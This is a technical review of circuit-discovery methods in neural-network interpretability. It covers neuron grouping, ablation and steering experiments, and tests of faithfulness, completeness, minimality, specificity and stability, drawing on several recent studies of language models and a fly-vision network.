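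Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.005 times the sum of the five highest scores. If those five scores added up to 100, for example, a neuron would need a score of at least 0.5. The search returned 257 neurons, not counting the 12 always-active neurons they excluded by hand. They picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

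| Group | Neurons | Layers | Some of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | One specific to English, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | One specific to English, one multilingual, one for statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | All mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | One for words ending in "un" |

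The researchers tested each group by steering, which means multiplying the activations of all its neurons by the same number between −4 and 4. Multiplying by 0 is the same as zero ablation, and multiplying by a negative number reverses their sign. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. This result is the most convincing, because the model no longer used Texas but could still carry out the second step, finding a state's capital.

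They also tested the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group on its own. It is in layer 23, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. They used 50 questions of the same form about different cities and multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The first step, identifying the state the city is in, evidently still worked.

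Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents the step from state to capital in its hidden activations. A simpler possibility is that the neuron makes the model favour names of capitals, while other parts of the network look up which capital belongs to which state. Under either account, the model would name the state once the neuron is suppressed.

### What the hand selection leaves unproved

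The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257 the search found, and Arora and colleagues chose them based on their descriptions. They already knew the six categories from the work on Claude. A circuit for a question about state capitals is likely to contain some neurons with "capital" or "state" in their descriptions, and a researcher looking for those categories will probably find them. Arora and colleagues call the match between the two models striking, but it would be stronger evidence if someone unaware of the earlier result had grouped the neurons.

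Steering the 23 neurons shows that some of them affect the answer, but it does not test the other 234. Some of those may contribute as much but have less readable descriptions. To find out whether the 23 are enough, one could ablate the others and see whether the model still answers "Austin".

The group names also describe the neurons less precisely than the diagram suggests. Neither description in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. If these neurons respond to places in Texas generally, the model may already have identified the state by layer 5, and "Dallas" and "Texas" would not be separate steps.

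The choice of multiplier adds another uncertainty. A multiplier of −4 reverses an activation's sign and makes it four times its normal size, which may never happen in ordinary use. Steering can then produce an effect that the neurons do not normally have. A good comparison would be to steer random groups drawn from the same 257 neurons, choosing each group's multiplier just as freely.

A sensible label does not show that a group matters. For example, the six neurons in the "state" group may have backups elsewhere, or they may respond to the word "state" without contributing much to the answer.

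### Automatic grouping and description

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. ADAG (automatically describing attribution graphs) replaces the hand selection with a procedure that groups all the neurons in a circuit and describes each group.

The procedure gives each neuron two lists of numbers. One shows how much of the neuron's activation came from each input token, and the other shows how much the neuron contributed to each of the five highest output scores. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $x_i$ an input token's vector and $y_j$ an output score, the entries are

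$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = a\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial a}$$

with gradients from RelP. Two neurons belong together if they respond to the same words and have similar effects on the answer. Arora and colleagues measure the similarity of the input lists, $A$, and of the output lists, $C$, on a scale from −1 to 1. They replace negative values with zero and take the harmonic mean:

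$$S = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

If $A$ is 0.9 and $C$ is 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.5, but their harmonic mean is 0.18. If $C$ is negative, $S$ is 0. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" therefore stay separate if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it.

They average $S$ over all the questions on which both neurons appear, then divide the neurons into groups with spectral clustering, a standard algorithm. With 64 groups, none of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3% for *k*-means. The groups were also much more even in size. But the silhouette score was only 0.19, so many neurons could almost as easily have gone into another group. Researchers also have to choose the number of groups by hand.

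One language model proposes a label as the description, and another predicts the numbers in the lists from the label alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On the hand-made groups from the "Texas" circuit, the language model's labels for inputs averaged 0.77 and a human expert's averaged 0.78. For outputs, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65. However, the language model's score was the best of 20 attempts, and its labels were tested on the same questions it had seen when writing them. The comparison would be fairer if it used new questions and the expert could also choose the best of several attempts.

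Arora and colleagues then ran the whole procedure on the capitals questions and set the activations in each group to zero. The table shows the top answer after ablation for questions whose correct answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta.

| Group ablated | Austin question | Sacramento question | Atlanta question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | California, 87.1% | Georgia, 96.5% |
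| "Capital city initiation" | Austin, 87.9% | Sacramento, 93.8% | Georgia, 80.9% |
| "State name bias" | Austin, 94.1% | Sacramento, 74.2% | Atlanta, 43.6% |
| Group named after a place in the relevant state | Austin, 52.7% | Sacramento, 89.1% | Georgia, 75.8% |

Without ablation, the model answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Of the 25 groups tested on that question, only ablating "capital city first token" changed the top answer. Ablating "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating any one of 22 other groups left "Austin" above 94%. Many groups therefore have little effect on their own, at least when they are ablated rather than steered by a chosen multiplier.

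The results for the other two questions are mixed. Ablating "capital city first token" made the model name the state each time, which agrees with the single-neuron test. But ablating "Los Angeles California" had only a small effect on the Sacramento question, so its role is less clear than that of "Dallas Texas". On the Atlanta question, several ablations left "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%, so the intact model probably gets this question wrong. Ablating "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, which fits the label well.

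The labels are less stable. In its tables, *ADAG* labels the same group "not[factual city answers]" in one place and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another, which would lead a reader to very different conclusions.

Automation lets researchers study far more examples. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs, and they also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that affect whether the model gives harmful medical advice. But every application starts with a researcher choosing a behaviour to study.

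### Neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues reverse the order by first searching for neurons that are repeatedly important on the same prompts, then asking what those neurons do. They study one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

For each of about ten million prompts, they estimate how much each neuron affects the model's most likely next token. The score is the absolute value of activation times gradient, measured at the last token of the prompt. They keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt.

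This simple score finds at least some neurons that researchers had already identified with a more computationally intensive method. Feucht and colleagues had reported 28 neurons in layer 18 that add numbers. On ordinary addition, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28, and on questions about weekdays, they included 14 of the 15 relevant neurons. A random choice of 40 from the layer's 14,336 neurons would usually include none.

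The next step is to count how often each pair of neurons appears together. Common neurons often appear together by chance, so Shilov and colleagues compare each count with the number expected by chance. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 31. If they appear together on 1,300, the excess is nearly ten standard deviations. The method connects two neurons if the excess is at least eight standard deviations and they appear together on at least five prompts.

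The pairs form a network, which the Leiden algorithm divides into communities with many strong connections inside them. A resolution setting controls how finely it divides the network. Shilov and colleagues pool the results from six resolutions, because some communities appear at only one of them. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are among the top five in their layer on more than a fifth of prompts. They keep only communities of up to 128 neurons. At one resolution alone, 5,281 communities passed the tests described below on at least ten new prompts.

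These communities are not full circuits, because a connection between two neurons shows that they tend to be important together, not that one influences the other. The method also considers only the last token of each prompt, so it could not recover the whole "Texas" circuit if some of the neurons contribute at "Dallas" and others at the end of the question.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency

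Neurons that appear together may not work together, so Shilov and colleagues test each community by ablation on about ten million further prompts. They measure the damage with KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention and is 0 if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a word, an ablation that lowers the word's probability to 50% gives a divergence of about 0.7, and one that lowers it to 82% gives about 0.2.

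A community counts as explaining a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers.

| Test | What they set to zero in those layers | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

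The last test is needed because some layers hardly matter on a given prompt. Without it, any group in those layers would look sufficient, since removing everything else would do little harm. Keeping the always-on neurons also avoids some of the problems with zero ablation, because zero is an especially unnatural value for them.

"Sufficient" has a narrow meaning here, because attention and the MLPs in the other 31 layers work normally when a community is tested in one layer. The share of explained prompts falls from 10.3% when a community must pass in at least one layer to 8.7% for at least four and 3.3% for at least twelve.

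Some communities will pass by chance because there are thousands of them and many sets of layers to try. Shilov and colleagues got their 3% random baseline by shuffling neurons between communities within each layer, which preserves every community's size and layers. In the same experiment, communities based on the gradient score explained 9.9% of prompts. Those built from the neurons with the largest activations, without gradients, explained only 2.5–2.7%, no more than the shuffled ones. How strongly neurons activate therefore seems to be a poor guide to which ones work together.

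Most communities act on particular words or phrases. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% lower the probability of a particular word. Grammar accounts for only 3% of communities but 15% of the explained prompts, because grammatical choices come up often. A language model assigned these categories, and Shilov and colleagues warn that its labels may be wrong or too broad. One community of nine neurons chooses between "is" and "are" after "there", and another of seven helps copy a name from earlier in the text.

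### The six neurons behind "an"

The most detailed example, the group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an", has one neuron in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Ablating the six neurons changes the top prediction to "crucial", which is ungrammatical after "an".

The full community that these six neurons come from passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows that the community rarely passes on other prompts, but not that it works on most uses of "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore took 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them. Ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the six and four always-on neurons, and ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six MLPs, gave a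 median of 0.053.

Ablating the six neurons did more damage than ablating nearly all the neurons in their layers (median divergence 3.15). Without the six, the remaining neurons seem to push the prediction further in the wrong direction.

To see how the six neurons in the community work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed. In every test, they removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones. This removal causes an average divergence of 0.06 even with all six neurons present, so 0.06 must be subtracted to get the damage from removing members of the community.

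| Community neurons kept | Divergence | Damage above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 | 0–0.01 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 2.14 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 | About 0.14 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.50 |

For the neurons in layers 5 and 14, the interaction term is

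$$I(5,14) = 0.59 - D(5) - D(14)$$

Removing either neuron alone does at most 0.01 damage, so the result is between 0.57 and 0.59. Nearly all the damage appears only when both are removed.

Removing the layer-12 neuron as well raises the damage to 2.14. The three neurons do at most 0.03 damage when removed separately. The pair in the table does the most damage of any pair, so the three pairs can account for at most 3 × 0.59 = 1.77. The three-way interaction term is therefore at least 2.14 − 1.77 = 0.37.

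A search that kept only neurons with a noticeable effect when ablated alone would have missed this community, since even a threshold of 0.02 would have excluded all six neurons. It also would not have revealed that the layer-14 neuron is special, although that neuron can perform most of the community's function by itself. Testing every pair would not have met the study's standard for necessity, because the most damaging pair produces a divergence of 0.65, just under the required 0.7.

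Shilov and colleagues also use gradients to score one neuron at a time, but they keep the top five in every layer. They can therefore select a neuron with a tiny individual effect, as long as most others in the same layer have even less effect. They then use counts over millions of prompts to connect the six.

Shilov and colleagues describe the community as "redundant voting". This need not mean that any neuron compensates when another is removed. Suppose each of six neurons adds 2 to the gap between the model's scores for a word with a vowel and one with a consonant, and the rest of the network contributes −4. With all six, the gap is 8 and the vowel gets almost all the probability. Removing one neuron leaves a gap of 6 and a divergence of about 0.002. Removing three gives a divergence of 0.13, and removing all six gives 4.0. This resembles the measured pattern, even though the neurons'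 effects on the gap simply add up. In this example, the interaction comes from converting scores to probabilities. Repeating the 64 tests using the score gap as the measure would show how much of the interaction remains.

Not every community has redundant neurons. In the one that copies names, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating neurons one at a time would easily reveal that neuron, so a search that relies on this method will tend to find behaviours that depend on one neuron and miss those that several neurons contribute to.

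### Coalitions from pairwise scores

Chowdhury and colleagues, whose models match documents to search queries, use pairwise synergies to form the groups in the first place.

In their game, a neuron's value for a group is its average synergy score with its three best partners in that group. If those scores are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the value is 0.3. Adding a fourth partner with a score of 0.05 would not change it. If two groups contain the same best partners, the smaller group ranks higher for the neuron.

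The algorithm can't check every possible set of neurons to see whether its members would fit better in a group of their own, so it samples 800,000 sets of two to ten neurons. It draws an arrow from each neuron to its best partners and looks for groups whose arrows point only to neurons in the same group. It removes those groups and repeats the process with the remaining neurons until each one has a group.

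Because only the three best partners count, a coalition can contain many pairs with low or even negative scores. A large coalition may therefore be a chain in which each neuron has a few strong partners, rather than a set of neurons that all interact.

In theory, the method guarantees that few sampled sets of neurons would do better outside their coalitions, but this requires a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of neurons. For a layer of 14,336 neurons and the chosen settings, the formula gives about 24 billion samples, up to an unstated constant factor, and the experiments used about 30,000 times fewer. Unless that constant is very small, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the evidence for the coalitions has to come from the ablations.

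In those cases, removing a synergy group lowered performance by 0.10 to 0.17. Removing a coalition based on the other measure, which uses activation correlations and output weights but no ablations or interaction terms, lowered it by 0.06 to 0.10, about 60% as much. A good part of the result may therefore come from how the algorithm forms groups rather than from synergy.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared each coalition's average activation with statistics that search engines use, such as the share of query words that appear in a document. The best-matching statistic explained 55–67% of the variation in a synergy group's activation, compared with 10–18% for clusters. Labeling groups this way is a useful alternative to naming neurons from their top examples because anyone can calculate the label, but it works only if researchers already have a list of plausible quantities.

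The coalition method assigns each neuron to only one group, which is a poor fit for polysemantic neurons. Shilov and colleagues' communities have the same limit at any one resolution. The coalition method also leaves out attention and calculates its scores from a single layer, so it could not have found the "an" community, whose six neurons are all in different layers.

### Training models to have small circuits

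Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

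To find a circuit, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform a task well when every other component was fixed at its mean value. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that performed similarly on code. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects either kind of quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. Unlike the "Texas" circuit, this one explains why the model attends to a particular token.

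Gao and colleagues tested a prediction based on another circuit, in which the model decides how many square brackets to close by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause the model to close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers have rarely used neuron circuits to predict new failures, and a successful prediction is much better evidence for a circuit than a set of plausible labels.

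These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. More complex tasks still involve neurons with several roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that people can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones.

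Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and added layers that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. The method could eventually help explain existing models, but so far the evidence comes from simple tasks in a four-layer model.

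## Testing the finished circuit

Researchers who publish a circuit claim that its neurons can produce the behaviour, that the network relies on them, that none of them is unnecessary, and that they contribute more to this behaviour than to others. They test these claims by ablating parts of the network and measuring the behaviour again on inputs that were not used to build the circuit.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result for a good circuit |
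|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The behaviour remains |
| Completeness | Ablates the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Minimality | Removes the circuit's units one at a time | Each removal weakens the behaviour |
| Specificity | Ablates the circuit and measures other behaviours | The other behaviours survive |
| Stability | Repeats the search on new examples | The search returns much the same circuit |
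| Random comparison | Runs the same tests on random circuits of equal size | The random circuits do much worse |

### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness, as in the subject-verb tests, places the behaviour with only the circuit working on a scale from 0 (every candidate unit ablated, $m(\emptyset)$) to 1 (the full network, $m(M)$). Completeness uses the same scale for $m(M \setminus C)$, the behaviour with only the circuit ablated:

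$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Many papers use the words sufficiency and necessity for the same two properties.

A circuit can pass the first test and fail the second if other neurons can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model's score for "are" might be 4 higher than its score for "is", with two groups of neurons, A and B, each able to produce almost the whole gap. With both groups ablated, the gap is 0. A researcher finds group A and calls it the circuit. With only A working, the gap is 3.8, so faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. With only A ablated, B keeps the gap at 3.6, so completeness is 3.6/4 = 0.9, when it should be near 0. Group A is one way the model can choose the verb, but ablating it leaves the behaviour nearly intact.

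A faithfulness well above 1 is also a bad sign. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied flyvis, a network that estimates motion from video and has the same wiring plan as the fruit fly's visual system. It has 64 cell types and 604 connections, each standing for all the links from one cell type to another. A search for sets of connections that kept at least 80% of the network's output found sets of only two to eight connections. But with most of the network removed, the output was erratic. It sometimes had the wrong sign or was more than three times its normal size, and in a few cases it was more than 1,000 times too large. Dhawan then tested the same sets on eight short clips, requiring the output to have roughly the right direction and between half and twice its normal size. The sets passed on at most two clips.

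The test must also remove everything the diagram leaves out. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared two ways of testing circuits whose edges join attention heads and MLP blocks. The lenient test keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one in the diagram, while the strict test keeps only the edges in the diagram. If a diagram shows one edge from a component that feeds 50 others, the lenient test also keeps the other 49. In the most extreme case, the circuit's accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the lenient test than under the strict one.

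### How the replacement value changes the score

CircuitKIT is a software library from the company Lexsi Labs for finding and testing circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) use it in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* to test each circuit in two ways. In one test, they replace all activations outside the circuit with those from a matched prompt that has a different answer, and in the other, they set them to zero. They enter both results into the faithfulness formula, with the full model's score on the matched prompt in place of $m(\emptyset)$.

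For the name-completion task in Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers found a neuron-level circuit that scored a perfect 1.00 with the matched prompt and 0.24 with zeros. The circuit contained 825,754 of the model's 1,179,648 units, or 70%, because the researchers had set the library to drop 30%. About 89% of the model's units appear to belong to attention, since the total equals 131,072 MLP neurons plus 2,048 output values for each of 512 attention heads.

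The perfect score is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because most of the model was still working normally and the rest received activations from a nearly identical sentence. The low score is hard to interpret because about 354,000 units were set to zero, and much of the loss may be what Li and Janson call spoofing. Mean or optimal ablation would better show how much of the behaviour the circuit can produce without the other 30%.

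The results of the two tests differed even more for a circuit for refusing harmful requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The circuit recovered 85% of the behaviour with matched prompts but scored −2.61 with zeros, which means that in isolation it favoured complying. Seth and colleagues also built circuits for two tasks in each of six models. All twelve scored at least 0.91 with matched prompts, but their scores with zeros ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. If a paper reports only one of these scores, the same circuit can look very good or very bad depending on which one it reports.

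Replacement values can also contain information about the correct answer. When Dhawan set all the connections outside a candidate circuit to zero, a search found no set of up to 60 connections that passed on six of the eight clips, in any of ten trained networks. When Dhawan instead replaced each ablated connection's signal with its average on the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. In 13 of those 16, the set contained no path from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that reads out the motion, so it could not have carried any information about the clip. The information came from the averages, which differ between clips. To avoid this when scoring single connections, Dhawan took the averages from other clips, with motion in other directions.

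The experiment with zeros also shows how poorly single ablations predict which connections a circuit needs. Dhawan had measured the real effect of ablating each of the 604 connections, so errors in gradient estimates could not distort the ranking. Even so, circuits built from the top-ranked connections needed a median of 320 connections to pass. Ablating one connection can have very little effect when the other 603 are working, but ablating hundreds of such connections at once removes signals that the top-ranked ones depend on.

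### Self-repair and the search for backups

Self-repair also complicates completeness tests. After an ablation, later parts of a language model sometimes change their output, which partly offsets the loss. McGrath and colleagues described this in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect.

Self-repair makes a component look less important than it normally is. If a component contributes 3 to the output, and ablating it raises a later component's contribution from 1 to 3, the output falls by only 1. A researcher can measure the repair by repeating the ablation while holding the later component at its original value. The output then falls by 3, so the size of the repair is 2.

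This check works only if the researcher knows which component does the repairing. Otherwise, the researcher can remove the whole circuit and search again in what is left. If the search finds a second circuit that performs the task well, that circuit is a backup, and a diagram that omits it is incomplete.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, made this check on circuits for animacy, the distinction between living agents and inanimate things. After "The victim was examined by the", a model should favour words for people, and after "The victim was blinded by the", it should favour words for things or events. They looked for circuits in four models with up to about 4 billion parameters, using integrated gradients to score the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. In each model, ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced the behaviour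 to less than a tenth of its normal strength, while ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. They then removed these core edges, and separately the full circuit, and searched again for a backup circuit, but neither search found a strong one.

The second search adds less evidence than it seems to, because a negative result was likely once the behaviour had collapsed under the first ablation. If a backup had been able to take over, much of the behaviour would have survived. The search was still worth running because it could have found a backup whose contribution other components were cancelling out.

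Some of the highest-ranked edges are also at the beginning of the model, especially the one from the input to the first MLP block. Cutting it may deprive every later component, including any backups, of information about the verb, and may also harm the model's handling of language in general. Punzo and colleagues compare the damage with that from cutting other edges, but measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours would show whether those 20 edges are specific to animacy.

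### Minimality

A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. To test a unit $i$, a researcher ablates it together with everything outside the circuit and measures how much faithfulness falls:

$$\text{minimality of } i = \text{faithfulness}(C) - \text{faithfulness}(C \setminus \{i\})$$

A unit can have a value near 0 because it is unnecessary or because other units can replace it. If the circuit contains both groups from the earlier example, A and B, every neuron in it may have a value near 0, because either group can replace the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any one of the six neurons in the "an" community caused no noticeable harm, but removing all six ruined the prediction.

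A researcher can avoid removing all the backups at once by removing one unit at a time, retesting after each removal, and stopping when every remaining unit is necessary. In the example, this would leave only A or only B. The resulting circuit would be faithful and minimal, but its completeness would be about 0.9. Minimality and completeness therefore conflict whenever a network has backups, and a researcher has to decide whether the circuit should show one way of producing the behaviour or all of them.

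The order of removal can determine which units remain. Dhawan searched for sets of cell types that preserved the direction preferences of eight kinds of motion-detecting cell, and succeeded in six of ten trained networks. Each of these sets added between 71 and 164 connections to a common core. Removing unnecessary connections one by one left 13 to 31 of them, and no further single removal was possible. However, 455 of the 615 steps involved choices too close to settle numerically, so another run could have ended with different connections. The method also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, since removing two connections and adding back a third might give a smaller one.

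A circuit is also minimal only for a particular test. Dhawan's test required at least six of the eight kinds of cell to keep half of their preference for one direction over the opposite one, but did not limit how strongly they responded. When Dhawan also required the difference between the responses to the two directions to be between half and twice its normal size, four of the six original sets of cell types failed. A circuit will usually need more connections to pass a stricter test, so its size means little unless the researcher also states what it had to reproduce.

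In the animacy circuits, ablating the top 20 edges was enough to remove nearly all the behaviour, though these edges were a tiny part of each circuit. The smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness contained 1.74% of the model's edges, and the other three contained 7–13%. Because so little of the behaviour remained, ablating the other edges as well would reveal almost nothing about whether they matter.

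### Specificity

Removing certain neurons makes a whole language model collapse. A circuit made of these neurons would get a near-perfect completeness score for almost any behaviour, so a researcher also has to measure how much removing the circuit damages other behaviours.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) designed an experiment to separate the two kinds of damage. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. For each task, they scored every unit on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example. The units kept for at least half of the examples formed the task's circuit. They then ablated the circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

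To allow for the general effect of losing so many units, they also ablated a random set of the same size and type from outside the circuit. Their measure of necessity is

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{full model})}$$

If a model normally gets 80% of answers right, but 76% after the random ablation and 36% after removing the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (76 − 36)/80 = 0.5.

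For specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after the ablation of task $B$'s circuit, the specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 70 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 30 points on average. The gap is then 40 points. A gap of zero means that the task's own circuit matters no more than the others do on average.

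This formula compares how several circuits affect one task, but researchers usually want to know how one circuit affects several tasks. The two comparisons give the same number when averaged over all six tasks, because both then equal the average damage to a circuit's own task minus the average damage to other tasks.

| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
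|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |

On average, ablating a neuron circuit removed about half of the models' accuracy beyond the effect of a random ablation. The neuron circuits were also much more task-specific than circuits of whole components. Mean ablation made this difference larger, so it is not an artefact of setting neurons to zero. Ablating whole-component circuits found with integrated gradients harmed other tasks about as much as the task each circuit was found for. These circuits consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six shared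 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks.

The neuron circuits are only partly specific to their tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the colour and science questions, but ablating another task's circuit still removed 26–31% on these four tasks. Some of this cross-task damage is expected, because the two sets of science questions come from the same benchmark and their circuits share neurons. The rest could come from general-purpose neurons or spoofing. Ablating a circuit to remove one ability from a model is therefore likely to harm others.

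Name completion was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A similar experiment with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts had no effect, but ablating the highest-scoring features for each individual prompt made the correct name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while those that identify the name change from prompt to prompt. The comparison is not quite even, because the sets for individual prompts were at least four times as large.

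### Stability

Li and Subramani also measured consistency, the average share of an individual example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. It was 88.6% for whole components, but for neurons it was only 3.9% with integrated gradients and 4.5% with RelP. Only a small minority of neurons therefore recur across examples, although ablating them causes most of the damage described above.

The figure can be low even when the search works. Science questions about volcanoes and about digestion require different knowledge, so a correct search should return partly different neurons. In that case, the task is too broad for a single circuit. Each example's circuit also contained a tenth of the model's MLP neurons (about 24,000 in Gemma-2-2B), and many of those probably have low scores that change easily. But smaller circuits were still much less consistent than circuits of components, so circuit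 size can explain only part of the low figure.

Researchers can also repeat the whole search with new examples of the same kind. They often measure agreement between the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Punzo and colleagues repeated their search with three sets of examples, and the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0. Seth and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.92 across six models and two tasks. Large circuits overlap by chance, so these scores need a baseline. Two random circuits that each contain 70% of a model's components share about 49% of the components and together cover about 91%, which gives an index of 0.54. If their circuits were this large, as their settings suggest, the agreement is still above chance but less striking.

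Changing the scoring method had a much larger effect in Li and Subramani's experiment. Neuron circuits found for the same task with integrated gradients and with RelP had a Jaccard index of 0.16. For circuits of whole components, the index was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks.

To find out whether such differences mean anything, Makou and colleagues changed the inputs but kept the task the same. In this copying task, the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They sorted tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data and searched for circuits separately in each band, with a mixed sample as a control. They ran three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

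Circuits from different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But when Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands, edges found in only one band also helped in the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. The search removes edges one at a time, so when two edges can replace each other, a small change in the examples can decide which one it keeps.

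They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Before the search, they had found through ablations that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits differed in both structure and function. The tests on the copying task would still probably have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026.

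Despite the variation between bands, a researcher can therefore claim to have found one set of edges that can perform the task, but not that it is the only such set. Nor should the variation be treated as evidence that the model handles rare and common words in separate ways. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

The animacy circuits show a more serious instability. Punzo and colleagues tested them on sentence beginnings from another dataset, with names of people and things in place of common nouns. The full models chose correctly on 84–94% of these items, but the circuits did so on only 5% in GPT-2, 17% in Llama, 47% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The circuits mostly still worked when only the sentences or only the type of noun changed, although the accuracy of Qwen's circuit fell to 33% on the new sentences. A circuit that fails on inputs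 its label covers needs a narrower label, so Punzo and colleagues do not claim to have found a general animacy circuit.

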